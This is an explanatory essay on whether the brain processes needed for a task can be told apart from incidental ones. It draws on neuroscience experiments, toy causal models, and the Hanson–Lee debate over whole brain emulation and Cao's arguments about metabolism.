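# Can the brain processes a task needs be separated from the incidental ones?

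## What it means for a brain process to be needed or incidental

While a person or animal performs a task, such as pressing a lever when a light comes on, many brain processes occur at once. Some produce the press in response to the light, some keep the cells alive and supplied with energy, and others merely happen at the same time. Neuroscientists who want to explain how the task is performed have to tell these processes apart, and so do philosophers who ask what such an explanation must include.

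Separating needed processes from incidental ones is hard partly because task-related activity occurs almost everywhere in the brain. *Sensory coding and the causal impact of mouse cortex* reports that in one visual discrimination task, neurons in nearly every brain structure change their activity before the animal acts. Neurons whose activity predicts which action the animal will choose are rare and found in a few regions, such as the basal ganglia, the midbrain and the frontal cortex. It is unclear how much of the other activity the task needs.

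### Processes at several scales

A process is anything that happens in the brain over time, such as the activity of a whole region, the firing of one neuron, a pattern across many neurons, or a chemical change at the junction between two cells. For any of these, we can ask whether a task needs it. The roundworm *C. elegans* is a simple example because biologists know all of its neurons and the connections between them. The worm backs up when touched on the head. Craver, Glennan and Povich, in *Constitutive Relevance & Mutual Manipulability Revisited*, explain this response at several scales. Sensory neurons called ALML and ALMR turn the touch into an electrical signal. The signal travels through intervening networks to motor neurons and muscles, by way of chemical transmitters such as glutamate. All of this depends on receptors and on charged particles such as sodium ions.

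Whether something in the brain is needed for a task can depend on the scale at which it is studied. A region may matter a good deal even if no single neuron in it does, because neighbouring neurons compensate for the loss of any one cell. Patterns of activity are even harder to assess. *Time Is of the Essence* discusses an old dispute over whether brain rhythms and synchronised firing help to carry information around the brain or are by-products of the processes that carry it. Removing a rhythm always changes the firing of the neurons that make it up, so an experiment cannot test the rhythm alone. In *A call for more clarity around causality in neuroscience*, Barack, Miller and colleagues expect that the field will need different concepts of cause for cells, pathways and the activity of whole populations.

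At any scale, a part is relevant only to a particular task. Craver and his co-authors argue that a mechanism is always a mechanism of something the worm does, not of the worm itself. They define a behaviour by its input (the tap) and its output (the backward movement), and count a part as relevant if the input affects the part and the part affects the output.

### Five ways a process can stand to a task

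A brain process is *task-relevant* if it carries or transforms information that a stated task uses, so changing the process within its normal range would change performance. It is *incidental* if it occurs during the task but could be absent or different without changing performance beyond a stated *tolerance*, the largest loss of performance that still counts as performing the task. An *enabling condition*, such as blood supply, is necessary for the task but does not carry the information the task uses.

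The words "within its normal range" matter because almost anything in the brain will affect behaviour if it is changed drastically enough. Brushing the worm's head with a hair makes ALML fire faster. An experimenter can also overstimulate ALML until it dies, but, as Craver and colleagues point out, brushing cannot kill it. What happens after such overstimulation is poor evidence about what the neuron does when something touches the worm.

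The clause about information separates relevant processes from enabling ones, a contrast biologists describe as "instructive" versus "permissive". Anderson and Sternberg (2019), in *A myopic view of "necessity and sufficiency"*, explain it with a car. Petrol is permissive because the car needs it to move but goes no faster on a full tank than on half a tank. The accelerator is instructive because pressing it harder changes the speed. Quintana, Bounds and colleagues (2025), in *Dissociating instructive from permissive roles of brain circuits*, apply these terms to brain regions. An instructive region provides information that is used in the computation. A permissive region might only send a steady background signal that keeps another region responsive. Enabling processes can therefore include the firing of neurons, not only support such as blood supply.

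Not everyone would draw the line between components and enabling conditions here. Craver and his co-authors discuss the bottom bracket of a bicycle, the fitting in which the pedals' spindle turns. A rider cannot drive the bike by acting on the bracket, but pedalling would not move the bike without it, and they count it as a component of the mechanism. Under the definitions above, its counterparts in the brain are enabling conditions. Both sides agree on how the bicycle works but disagree about what belongs in the explanation.

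A similar difference in usage arises with the word "cause". According to Barack and colleagues, many neuroscientists would accept that when an animal has learned to fear a sound, the amygdala causes the fearful behaviour and the ear does not. People who say this are using "cause" to mean the events most central to producing the behaviour. If a cause is anything the behaviour depends on, the ear is a cause too. It is also task-relevant as defined here, because it carries the sound.

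"Needed" and "sufficient" have stricter meanings in logic than in the laboratory. In logic, one thing is needed for another if the second never occurs without the first, and sufficient if its presence guarantees the second. In the laboratory, researchers usually call a group of neurons needed when silencing it stops the behaviour, and sufficient when activating it produces the behaviour. Grace Lindsay, in The Transmitter's *Claims of necessity and sufficiency are not well suited for the study...*, objects that a brainstem structure said to be sufficient for a mouse's cries produces none without vocal cords and lungs. Only a large set of conditions together is sufficient. Anderson and Sternberg defend the laboratory usage as shorthand for experimental results, and say that no biologist takes it to mean anything more. The shorthand does little harm where everyone knows the missing conditions.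 Lindsay's stronger point is that researchers studying complex behaviour usually don't know them. The circuits between the activated neurons and the muscles may be in a state that nobody has measured, and another laboratory with a slightly different set-up may get a different answer.

The same caution applies to claims that a process is *not* needed. *From Engrams to Pathologies of the Brain* gives the example of the dentate gyrus, a part of the hippocampus. Several studies have argued that memory retrieval does not require it, yet activating it can be enough to bring a memory back. Those studies support the claim that retrieval can happen without the dentate gyrus under certain conditions, but not the stronger claim that the area plays no part.

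Many processes contribute without being strictly needed. Mckilliam (2024), in *A mechanistic alternative to minimal sufficiency as the guiding principle*, compares them to a turbocharger. Plenty of cars run without one, but disabling it in a car that has one reduces power and efficiency. In a neural example, *Somatosensory cortex shapes perceptual decision bias via the superior colliculus* reports that silencing a cortical area that responds to touch impaired detection only for stimuli near the threshold of what the animal could feel. An investigator who tested only strong stimuli, or who tolerated a few missed faint ones, would call the area incidental, and a stricter investigator would call it relevant, though the two could agree on every measurement.

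Finally, some processes are merely correlated with performance. Mckilliam's example is the tachometer, a dial that accurately shows engine speed. Interfering with the dial does not affect the wheels.

### A circuit with a relay, a monitor and a pump

A toy circuit shows how these categories get confused. It has an input I, a relay R, an output O, a monitor M and a pump P, and everything except the pump is either on or off. When I comes on, R comes on one step later, and R switches on both O and M one step after that. The pump powers all the other parts. Its level normally varies between 60 and 100 per cent, and the circuit works at any level above 20 per cent. The task is to turn O on whenever I has come on.

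Suppose an investigator runs 100 trials, 50 with the input and 50 without, and tries to guess the output from one element at a time. This is an example of *decoding*, which means predicting a stimulus, choice or movement from recorded activity. Guesses based on M are right on all 100 trials, while guesses based on P are right on about 50, the number expected by chance, because the pump's level is unrelated to the input. The investigator next silences each element in turn, then switches each one on (or, for the pump, up) with no input present.

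| Element | Predicts the output? | Effect of silencing it | Effect of driving it with no input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relay R | Yes, perfectly | Output stops | Output comes on |
| Monitor M | Yes, perfectly | None | None |
| Pump P | No | Output stops | None |

Anyone who relies on decoding will wrongly class M as needed and overlook P. Anyone who relies on silencing will class M correctly but put P in the same class as R. Both methods err because neither tests the full definition of a task-relevant process, which is that changing the process affects performance because the process carries information the task uses. Decoding tests only whether the process carries information, while silencing tests only whether changing it affects performance. Silencing is also a crude test, since it takes the pump from 60 or more down to zero, far outside its normal range. A gentler experiment that moved the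 pump from 90 to 70 would have found no effect on the output.

Real brains contain things like M. When the motor cortex issues a command to move, a copy of the command (an "efference copy") can go to the somatosensory cortex, which handles touch and body sense. *Machine Learning for Neural Decoding* warns that an investigator could therefore decode a movement from the somatosensory cortex before the movement begins, although that area does not generate it. *Inferring decoding strategies for multiple correlated neural populations* cites experiments in rodents and primates in which the areas most strongly correlated with an animal's choices were not the ones whose inactivation most affected those choices.

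Adding noise makes matters worse, because a bystander can then predict better than the cause does. Weichwald and Peters (2020), in *Causality in cognitive neuroscience*, give a three-line example:

X₁ = N₁
Y = X₁ + N_Y
X₂ = 10·Y + N₂

The N terms are independent random noise, each with a mean of zero and a variance of one. X₁ causes Y, and Y causes X₂, so forcing X₂ to any value does not change Y. The equations give X₁ a correlation with Y of about 0.71 and X₂ a correlation above 0.99. The best estimate of Y from both together is (X₁ + 10·X₂)/101. This formula gives a weight of 100/101 to X₂/10, which is a rough measurement of Y, and 1/101 to X₁, the only cause of Y in the formula. An investigator who ranked the variables by how well they predict Y would therefore place X₂ above the variable that causes Y.

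*The PSPACE-hardness of understanding neural circuits* (Sharma and Srivastava, 2020) formalises the logic of silencing. It models a circuit as a network of on-off neurons, in which silencing a neuron means holding it off throughout. A *sufficient set*, which the paper calls a degenerate circuit, is a set of neurons that still produces the behaviour when all the others are silent. A *vital set* contains at least one member of every sufficient set, so silencing it abolishes the behaviour. If the pump counts as an element, the toy circuit has two sufficient sets, one made up of I, R, P and O and the other of those four plus M. The smallest vital sets are R alone and P alone. These definitions don't distinguish the relay from the pump. The formal model avoids this problem because it contains only neurons and assumes they have power, so anyone who applies it to a brain has already separated signalling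 from upkeep.

The two differ in the last column of the table, and Anderson and Sternberg recommend this kind of experiment for telling them apart. With five elements and a single route from input to output, recording, silencing and driving are together enough to decide every case. They would no longer be enough if even a second relay were added alongside the first, because silencing either one alone would change nothing.

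### Whether a division exists, and whether anyone could find it

The description of the toy circuit stipulates what M does, but an investigator who has only recordings may be unable to discover it. Suppose that in a second circuit, R drives M and M drives O. If the recording instrument is too slow to separate the steps, both circuits yield the same record, in which everything comes on in some trials and nothing does in the others. Yet M is incidental in the first circuit and indispensable in the second. M's role is therefore not *identifiable* from such recordings, meaning that even an unlimited amount of this kind of data would not fix it uniquely. The investigator could determine M's role by silencing M once.

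Weichwald and Peters construct two models with the same property and no blurred timing. Both contain three variables and give the same probabilities for everything an observer could record. But if an experimenter sets the first variable to 3, the average of the second stays at 0 in one model and moves to 1.5 in the other.

Whether needed and incidental processes differ is a separate question from whether an investigator could tell them apart. Writers often confuse the two, usually by treating a method's failure to find a division as evidence that none exists. Craver and his co-authors avoid this by defining a relevant part as one that lies causally between input and output, and treating their test only as a way to find such parts. The test combines three experiments: inhibiting the part, stimulating it, and recording from it during the behaviour. It requires the part's activity to be of the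 same kind, and in overlapping ranges, in all three. A part that passes is relevant, but a part that fails may be relevant too. If one of a person's two kidneys is removed, for example, the other compensates, though both had been regulating the blood. Backup of this kind is common enough in the brain that, as *How to Characterize the Function of a Brain Region* notes, a given behaviour may have no single area that is both necessary and sufficient for it.

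Researchers can also make the opposite mistake and infer a boundary that the brain doesn't contain, because a cut-off applied to any set of measurements will divide the processes into those above it and those below.

There are three main views on whether a division between needed and incidental processes exists. The first is that the processes that produce a performance form a set that one could in principle specify apart from everything else in the brain. The second is that no such set exists, because signalling and the upkeep of cells depend on each other so closely that a description of the signalling alone would leave out things that determine what happens next. The third is that a division exists only relative to a task and a tolerance, and shifts when either changes. The definitions given earlier mention both, which fits the third view but doesn't rule out the first. Someone who holds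 the first view can accept that a task and a tolerance have to be stated and still maintain that the boundary stays in much the same place across most reasonable choices.

To discover which processes are needed, investigators can use three kinds of data. Behavioural data cover inputs and outputs, such as stimuli, choices, errors and reaction times. In the toy circuit, these are only I and O. Recordings add measurements of activity inside the brain during the behaviour, from electrodes that pick up single neurons to scans that track blood oxygen. In interventions, investigators change something inside the brain and observe the result. Interventions include stimulation, permanent lesions and *inactivation*, the temporary silencing of neurons by a drug, cooling or light.

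Weichwald and Peters illustrate what the first two kinds leave out with an imaginary experiment on alcohol and reaction time. An investigator has unlimited data on how much people drank, what their brain scans looked like and how fast they responded. When a new volunteer, Kim, comes to the laboratory, the investigator can confidently predict Kim's reaction time, but cannot tell from the same data where in the brain to release a drug that would counteract the alcohol. Finding that out requires intervening on particular parts of the brain, and the ways to do this in people are limited. Magnetic or electrical stimulation from outside the skull affects broad areas at once, and implanting electrodes on any large scale would be unethical. The number of experiments needed is another obstacle. Even if a system has no feedback loops, working out which variables drive which can require, in the worst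 case, a separate targeted intervention for each variable, or about 300 interventions if each neuron in the worm is a variable.

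## The case that the needed processes can be separated

The most explicit defence of the view that the needed processes can be separated comes from a dispute about copying brains. *Whole brain emulation* would mean scanning a particular brain in detail and building a software model that behaves in essentially the same way. No computer could track every molecule, so the project makes sense only if the model can leave out most of what happens in a brain.

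In *Emulation, Simulation, and the Human Brain* (2011), the journalist Timothy Lee argued that the brain processes a task needs could not be separated from the incidental ones. One computer can emulate another, Lee wrote, because engineers built the original to a specification that states which details of its operation matter. An emulator of an old games console reproduces those details and ignores the rest of the console's physics. Nobody wrote a specification for the brain, so anyone who models it has to guess which details matter. Lee argued that some of the guesses will be wrong and that small errors will grow into large ones, as they do in weather forecasts.

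Lee claims here that nobody knows which details matter, and that leaving details out will eventually change what the model does. The second claim, if true, would mean that there is no separable set to find. Robin Hanson, the economist whose predictions Lee was criticising, mainly answered that second claim.

### Selection in place of a specification

Hanson's *Signal Mappers Decouple*, on Overcoming Bias, starts from the signal processor, a device that has to keep a fixed relation between certain inputs and outputs, such as a hearing aid. Such a device always has vastly more degrees of freedom (independent ways its physical state can vary) than it has signals. Its case can warm up, its battery can run down, and all its atoms can jiggle. If these variations had much effect on the output, the device would fail. A working signal processor must therefore have only weak links between the channels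 that carry signals and the rest of its physical state, which is what Hanson means by decoupling.

Brains process signals too, and for millions of years natural selection has favoured brains that do it well. Hanson concludes that selection must have decoupled the brain's signals from most of its other physics. A brain should then have a fairly simple description, consisting of its signals and how each part turns incoming signals into outgoing ones. The weather has no such description because nothing selected it to keep outputs tied to inputs.

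A rough calculation shows how weak the links have to be. Suppose a cell should fire when its input passes a threshold, and 1,000 irrelevant variables each push that input up or down at random by a typical amount c. If the pushes are independent, their combined effect is about √1000 × c, or 32c, so c must be below about 0.03 to keep the total below one unit. A cell could also correct for the disturbances, a possibility Hanson does not discuss. A model of that cell could leave out both the disturbances and the correction, but not just one of them.

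The economist Bryan Caplan objected on Econlib (2012) that Hanson uses "signal processor" so broadly that even a rock counts, since it responds to other objects by moving or warming up. If everything is a signal processor, we learn nothing by calling the brain one. This is a fair complaint about the label, but the decoupling argument depends on something narrower, a history of selection for keeping outputs tied to inputs, which rocks lack.

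A reader's comment on Overcoming Bias raises a more serious objection. Selection may push brains only part of the way towards clean decoupling, because brains have to meet other constraints, such as size, and evolution can only modify what already exists. The commenter suspects that brains contain impurities that have become essential to how they process signals. Hanson's argument gives a reason to expect most physical details to have little effect, but it can't rule out exceptions that later adaptations came to rely on, a pattern that evolutionary theorists call generative entrenchment.

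### Artificial ears, drugs and knocks on the head

Hanson also cites artificial ears as evidence. About 200,000 people had them in 2011. The devices do not simulate the physics of a natural ear, but they let people do most of the same practical things. Hanson expects, however, that someone with one ear of each kind could tell the difference.

The example suggests that most of the ear's physical detail is incidental to ordinary hearing, but it is weaker evidence about the brain. Lee points out in *Reply to Hanson on Brain Emulation* that engineers had known for more than a century how to turn sound into electrical signals. They knew what an ear has to do and built a different device to do it, so they never had to examine an ear to discover which of its details mattered. Nobody has a comparable account of what most brain circuits have to do. This is a good objection to treating the ear as a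 model for how to copy a brain, but it leaves open whether the brain's needed processes can also be separated from its incidental ones.

The retina is a better test because it is nervous tissue that processes signals in several stages. Hanson expected artificial eyes to prove the point soon. Nine years later, Joseph Carlsmith reported in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020) that good artificial retinas still did not exist, largely because it is difficult to connect a device to the optic nerve. Software models had done better. A three-layer artificial neural network, which did not simulate the retina's chemistry, predicted the responses of salamander retinal cells to natural images with a correlation above 0.7. The cells' own variability limited the possible correlation to about 0.8. But the network had been tested on only a narrow range of images, and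 it did not reproduce how the retina adapts to different light levels.

Hanson's next example is that people on moderate doses of drugs can still do most of what most jobs require, even when the drugs interfere with neurotransmitters, the chemicals that carry signals between neurons. This is poor evidence for decoupling, because signalling by neurotransmitters is among the clearest cases of a process that tasks need. If people still perform well, either their signalling tolerates moderate changes or the standard of performance is loose. To test for decoupling, one would have to change something that carries no signal and check that behaviour stays the same.

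A light knock on the head comes closer to such a test. It jolts cells throughout the brain, and thinking continues much as before, so the brain's signals seem largely independent of small movements of the tissue. But the knock barely changes the brain's chemistry or connections, so it is not evidence that the signals are also independent of, say, temperature or a cell's energy supply.

Hanson's post on Overcoming Bias aims to show that emulations could replace people in most of the economy, and Hanson thinks an emulation equivalent to a brain on mild drugs would be good enough for that. A model could meet this loose standard and still lack processes that matter to finer performance. Hanson also accepts that nobody knows how many signal dimensions a brain has.

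### Strong links inside parts, weak links between them

Herbert Simon (1962), in *The Architecture of Complexity*, gives a more general reason to expect evolved systems to divide into parts. He imagines two watchmakers, Tempus and Hora, whose watches each have 1,000 pieces. If Tempus puts down an unfinished watch to answer the phone, it falls apart completely. Hora builds stable units of ten pieces, joins ten of those into a larger unit, and makes a watch from ten of the larger units, so an interruption destroys only the unit he is working on. If each watchmaker has a 1% chance of being interrupted whenever he adds a piece, Tempus needs about 2.3 million steps on average to finish a watch and Hora about 1,170. Tempus therefore takes about 2,000 times as long, though Simon's own rougher estimate was 4,000. Simon infers that complex forms evolve much faster when stable intermediate forms exist,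 and that this is why so many complex systems in nature consist of parts within parts.

In many of these systems, the elements inside a part affect one another strongly, while the parts affect one another weakly. Simon calls such systems *nearly decomposable*. Each part behaves almost independently of the others in the short run, and in the long run depends on them only through some aggregate, such as an average.

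Simon's example is a building with well-insulated rooms, each divided into cubicles by thin partitions. The entries below are for two rooms, A and B, with two cubicles each. They show how fast one cubicle's temperature changes, in degrees per hour, for each degree of difference from another cubicle.

| | A1 | A2 | B1 | B2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A1** | – | 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| **A2** | 1 | – | 0.01 | 0.01 |
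| **B1** | 0.01 | 0.01 | – | 1 |
| **B2** | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1 | – |

A1 and A2 start at 30 and 10 degrees, and B1 and B2 at 12 and 8. The difference between two cubicles in the same room shrinks at 2 × 1 + 2 × 0.01 = 2.02 per hour, while the difference between the two rooms' averages shrinks at 4 × 0.01 = 0.04 per hour. After two hours, the 20-degree difference inside room A has fallen to about 0.35 degrees, but the 10-degree difference between the rooms is still about 9.2. Someone who ignored room B would expect room A to average 20 degrees and would be wrong by less than 0.4.

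After two days the difference between the rooms has fallen to about 1.5 degrees, and anyone predicting room A's temperature can no longer ignore room B. But they only need to know room B's average temperature, because how the heat is spread between B1 and B2 makes no difference.

If signalling and cell upkeep were related in this way, neuroscientists could study a short task while treating upkeep as a constant background. Simon's argument doesn't establish that they are. The watchmakers show why a system might have stable parts, but Simon claims only that some systems of this kind are nearly decomposable. How many qualify depends on how weak the links between parts must be. Simon also observes that nerve cells allow strong and specific interactions over long distances. He identifies household consumption as an exception in the economy, since it has strong links to most other sectors. The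 brain's energy supply might be a similar exception.

Dividing a system into parts is different from separating needed processes from incidental ones, since a task may need more than one part. Heat flow between rooms is also a favorable example, because temperature differences die away. In a system that amplifies differences, a weak link between parts can matter quickly. If a disturbance starts at one-thousandth the size of a signal and doubles at every step, it is about as large as the signal after ten steps.

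### A level below which detail stops mattering

Lee's comparison with the weather is about this kind of amplification. In *Whole Brain Emulation*, a roadmap for the technology, Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) accept that small events in the brain can have large effects, citing an experiment in which stimulating individual neurons influenced an animal's sensory decisions. They still assume that the brain has what they call *scale separation*. When processes differ enough in size, energy or speed, the larger or slower ones can become insensitive to the details of the smaller or faster ones. For example, a computer's logic depends on electric currents, but a programmer can predict what the computer will do from its bits alone. Turbulent fluids lack this property, so predicting their large-scale motion requires simulating the small-scale motion too.

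A level of description has *causal closure* if its future depends only on its own present state and inputs, not on finer detail. Sandberg and Bostrom assume that the brain has at least one such level between atoms and the whole organ. It might be the synapse, the junction between two neurons, where a simple rule for how signals change could replace the detailed chemistry. It might also be lower, where a model could track chemical concentrations instead of individual molecules. They state that this is an assumption, and that emulation would be infeasible if it were false.

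Participants at a 2007 workshop on brain emulation informally estimated how much detail an emulation would need, on a scale of eleven levels. Most chose levels 4 to 6. Level 4 is a network of neurons that fire and have changing synapses, level 5 adds electrical details such as ion channels and voltages, and level 6 adds the concentrations of neurotransmitters and of metabolites, the chemicals involved in a cell's metabolism. People who attend such a workshop are not a random sample of experts, yet even some of them thought a model might have to include some of the processes that maintain the cell.

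Scale separation does not require a model to predict exactly what a brain will do. Sandberg and Bostrom note that a system of only three neurons can be chaotic, meaning that tiny differences in its starting state grow until its behaviour diverges. But brains are also noisy, and the same brain would probably behave differently if it lived through the same day twice. They therefore suggest that a model's errors need only be smaller than the brain's own noise, so that the model does something the original might have done. This answers much of the weather objection, because a forecast has to match the weather that actually occurs, while an emulation doesn't have to match what the original actually does. It doesn't help with errors that always push in the same direction, which could make a model drift into behaviour that the original would never show.

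A causally closed level of description would let investigators ignore finer detail, but it would not settle which processes a task needs, because a complete description at that level would still include incidental ones. In the toy circuit, for example, the relay and the monitor operate at the same scale, but only the relay is needed.

### How much of the brain a task needs

Carlsmith separates the needed processes from the incidental ones inside each cell. His report for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy estimates how much computing power would be enough to match the brain's performance of tasks. He assumes that a process inside a cell matters to a task only if it affects the signals the cell sends to other cells, so a model that reproduces those signals can leave out everything else the cell does.

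On this basis, Carlsmith finds it plausible that 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ basic arithmetic operations per second would be enough. Sandberg and Bostrom estimate that simulating the random behaviour of single molecules would take about 10⁴³. If both figures are right, separating the signals from the rest would cut the work by a factor of at least 10²⁶. Carlsmith says the evidence is far from conclusive. The lower estimate also already depends on judgements about which details matter, so it is not independent support for separation.

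The right level of description could be coarser still. Carlsmith cites work by Wärnberg and Kumar (2017) suggesting that the activity of a local network of thousands of neurons varies along only about ten dimensions. Choosing too fine a level can lead to a large overestimate, as a computer chip illustrates. The V100, an AI processor, has about 2 × 10¹⁰ transistors and a clock that ticks about 10⁹ times a second. Counting one operation per transistor per tick gives 2 × 10¹⁹ operations per second, but the chip can perform only about 10¹⁴. The estimate is 200,000 times too high, even though the chip's designers knew exactly which details mattered.

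Carlsmith also asks whether whole regions could be left out. The cerebellum, at the back of the brain, contains about 69 billion neurons, roughly 80 per cent of the total. A very small number of people don't have one. Some reports describe their intelligence as only mildly affected, if at all, but other researchers dispute this, and some of these people have severe impairments. In a study of 71 patients who had one hemisphere removed or disconnected to treat severe epilepsy, IQ changed by less than 15 points in 34 of the 53 for whom Carlsmith gives a comparison.

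These cases show that people can perform many tasks without large parts of the brain. They are weaker evidence that the same parts are idle in everyone else, because a brain that develops without a cerebellum may work differently. Carlsmith doesn't reduce the estimate by 80 per cent, because the cerebellum is only about a tenth of the brain's volume and mass, and skills such as neurosurgery or calligraphy may depend on it. Carlsmith also thinks it would be surprising if evolution had kept large regions that use a lot of energy but do nothing necessary. The full range of human tasks probably needs most of the brain, even though any one task may need only part of it.

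### Whether good models of each cell type would be enough

Lee replied to Hanson, complaining that the claim had changed. Hanson had earlier said that people could scan a brain and copy it without understanding how it works. Now, Lee argued, they would have to identify the brain's signals and what each part does to them, which seems to require a good deal of understanding. Hanson responded, in an addition to the post on Overcoming Bias, that they would need only decent models of how each type of cell processes signals. Good models of some types already existed, and researchers would have to produce the rest. Those models and a scan of the connections should be enough to reproduce the behaviour of the whole brain, whether or not anyone understood it.

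How much computation it takes to imitate neurons depends on how complicated they are. Carlsmith describes a simple model of a neuron that reproduces many known firing patterns with 13 operations per simulated millisecond. Beniaguev and colleagues (2020), whose work Carlsmith also discusses, needed a seven-layer artificial neural network to imitate a detailed simulation of a single cortical neuron, using about ten million operations per millisecond. A much smaller network was enough once they removed the effects of one type of receptor. They thought further searching would probably find a smaller network for the full neuron too, so ten million is an upper bound. Checking any such model against a real neuron was difficult in 2020 because researchers could not record or stimulate all of a neuron's inputs at once.

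A model can also pass one test and fail another. Carlsmith discusses a circuit of about 30 neurons that produces rhythmic movements in crustacean stomachs. Simple models reproduce its rhythms well. But Eve Marder, who studies the circuit, told Carlsmith that some of its biological mechanisms help it move smoothly between modes of operation, which most models fail to capture. An investigator who tested only a steady rhythm could wrongly class those mechanisms as incidental.

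The worm *C. elegans* shows that a map of neurons and their connections, or *connectome*, is not enough on its own to simulate an animal's behavior. Biologists have had the worm's connectome since 1986, but according to Carlsmith, no simulation as of 2020 behaved like the real worm across a wide range of situations, and a lack of computing power did not seem to be the main reason. Hanson never claimed that the connections would be enough without cell models. But his argument depends on obtaining "decent" models of every cell type in a human brain, which is a demanding condition if they are this hard to obtain for a worm.

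Lee also objected that people can know all the parts of a system and still be unable to predict the whole, and gave protein folding as an example. Biologists knew a great deal about the chemistry of proteins, but Lee thought even the most powerful computers were unlikely to predict the shape of an arbitrary protein within our lifetimes, because the general problem is thought to be NP-hard. Roughly, this means that no known method solves every case efficiently as the cases get larger.

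That prediction failed within a decade. By the end of 2020, Google DeepMind's AlphaFold program could predict the shapes of many proteins about as accurately as laboratory experiments could measure them. One of Lee's readers had already pointed out that the argument relied on NP-hardness, which concerns the hardest cases, and that typical cases may be much easier. Lee agreed that this was an important caveat.

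Lee's point still partly holds. AlphaFold learned from a large collection of protein shapes that laboratories had already measured, and it predicts the final shape without simulating how the protein folds, so its success doesn't show which folding steps were needed. Similarly, a program could predict a person's behaviour just as well without showing which brain processes are needed and which are incidental.

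Lee also argued that natural selection does not depend on whether a system is mathematically tractable. This may be true even if Hanson is right about decoupling, since selection could protect the brain's signals from interference while leaving them very hard to compute. Sandberg and Bostrom list as separate assumptions that a suitable level of description exists and that a practical computer could simulate the brain at that level. Even in 2011, protein folding was an argument against only the second assumption.

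## The case that computation and cell upkeep cannot be pulled apart

Hanson expected natural selection to have shielded the brain's signals from most of its other physical processes. In *Multiple realizability and the spirit of functionalism*, the philosopher Rosa Cao (2022) also reasons from evolution but reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. Evolution builds new functions out of whatever cells already contain, and much of that is machinery for staying alive, so Cao argues that the brain's metabolic and informational processes have become "inextricably intertwined". If so, a description of the signals alone would omit some of what determines the next signal.

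Cao's immediate target is *multiple realizability*, the claim that systems made of very different materials can have the same kinds of mental state. In a well-known thought experiment, a person's neurons are replaced one by one with chips that have the same inputs and outputs, and the person is supposed to go on talking as before. This is persuasive if a neuron has only a few inputs and one output, the electrical pulse or *spike* that it fires. But real neurons also respond to gases and to chemicals that drift between cells, and they change internally as they work. Cao counts these changes as outputs too, because they alter how the neuron will respond next time. Fewer materials could do everything a replacement would then have to do.

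### ATP as fuel and as signal

Cells get energy by breaking down a small molecule called ATP. As fuel, ATP is an enabling condition, like the petrol in Anderson and Sternberg's car. But ATP also does other things, and Euan McLean quotes Cao's list of them in *Is the mind a program?*, an essay on whether software could reproduce a mind.

Outside neurons, non-neuronal brain cells (glia) called astrocytes use ATP to send waves of calcium activity to one another, and these waves alter the activity of neurons. ATP outside the cells also breaks down into adenosine, which inhibits firing and seems to be a main reason mammals get sleepy. Inside neurons, ATP is a source of cyclic AMP, a messenger that can change a neuron's response to several neurotransmitters in less than a second. Cyclic AMP also helps regulate the release of calcium from stores inside the cell, which can strongly and immediately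 affect how well the neuron releases neurotransmitter.

But two processes can share a molecule and still be separable. Some home networks send data over the same wires that power the lamps, and an engineer can describe the data without mentioning the lamps because the receiver filters out the power supply's slow oscillation. ATP's jobs would be inseparable if ordinary rises and falls in a cell's fuel changed its signals by enough to matter.

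*Adenosine signalling to astrocytes coordinates brain metabolism and function* examines one link between fuel and signalling in mice. It found that adenosine activates A2B receptors on astrocytes, which then process more glucose and release lactate, an extra source of energy for neurons. Removing these receptors from astrocytes changed the energy metabolism of the whole brain, prevented connections in the hippocampus from changing in strength, severely impaired recognition memory and disrupted sleep.

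Cutting what looks like a supply line therefore had a large effect on a mental task. But the experiment doesn't show that the supply line carries anything the task uses. According to Medical Xpress (2024), the same pathway mobilises energy stores in muscle and liver during exercise, which isn't evidence that the liver helps a runner choose a route. Adenosine does carry information here, but perhaps only about how much fuel the neurons need, which a mouse can't use to tell whether it has seen an object before. Removing a receptor is also the kind of drastic change that made the pump look just like the relay in the toy circuit.

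### Why evolution might tangle the two together

To explain the intertwining, Cao draws on *generative entrenchment*, an idea from the philosopher William Wimsatt. In *Generative Entrenchment, Modularity and Evolvability*, Wimsatt and Schank (2004) picture an organism as a network of elements, with arrows running from each element to those it affects. An element's entrenchment is how much of the network lies downstream of it. In their example, one path runs from element 16 through five others to element 3, which affects nothing further. A mutation that cuts the first arrow can disturb every later element on the path, whereas cutting the last arrow disturbs only element 3.

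Entrenched elements are hard to change safely. Suppose a change to one element has a 95 per cent chance of leaving each downstream element unharmed, and these chances are independent. If two elements lie downstream, the change has a 90 per cent chance of harming neither. If 50 do, the chance of harming none is about 8 per cent. Evolution therefore tends to preserve such elements and add new ones that depend on them, which entrenches the old ones further.

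Wimsatt and Schank tested the idea by altering a simulation by the biologist Stuart Kauffman, in which populations of 100 gene networks reproduced and mutated. Each network had 20 genes and 20 connections. Kauffman made every connection equally important to survival, and after 1,000 generations mutation had replaced about 45 per cent of the good connections at random. Wimsatt and Schank instead made a connection more important if more of the network lay downstream of it. Their networks lost about as many good connections as Kauffman's, but almost all the lost connections had little of the network downstream of them.

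McLean compares two programmers. Alice writes each new feature as a separate module. Bob is in a hurry, so he adds a few lines to whichever existing functions will get the feature working, and before long he can't change one part of the program without affecting the others. McLean expects natural selection to produce systems like Bob's program, because it does not plan ahead.

This is a good reason to expect a molecule as old and as widely used as ATP to have acquired extra jobs. But enabling conditions can be entrenched just as task-relevant processes can. Almost everything in the brain depends on its blood supply, so the blood supply is deeply entrenched whether or not it carries any information. Wimsatt and Schank also expect modular design and duplicated parts to reduce entrenchment, and they find it puzzling that complex organisms can keep evolving at all. Bob's program would eventually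 become almost impossible to improve, yet brains have kept changing for hundreds of millions of years, so selection must sometimes work more like Alice.

### An evolved circuit that used its own physics

An evolved circuit shows how hard it can be to separate signals from physics in a design that nobody planned. Thompson (1997), in *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics*, used artificial evolution to configure a real chip whose logic cells software can rewire. The circuit had to distinguish a 1 kHz signal from a 10 kHz one by holding its output at 0 volts for one and 5 volts for the other. It could use 100 cells but had no clock. Each cell passes on a signal in less than five billionths of a second, and one cycle of even the faster input lasts at least 20,000 times as long as that.

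The evolutionary program started with 50 random settings of the 1,800 bits that configure the cells. It loaded each setting onto the chip, measured how much the average output differed between the two inputs, and bred the next 50 mainly from the better performers, with a few mutations each. The procedure did not favour separate modules or require the cells to behave as the logic gates their designers intended. The last visible errors disappeared after about 4,100 generations.

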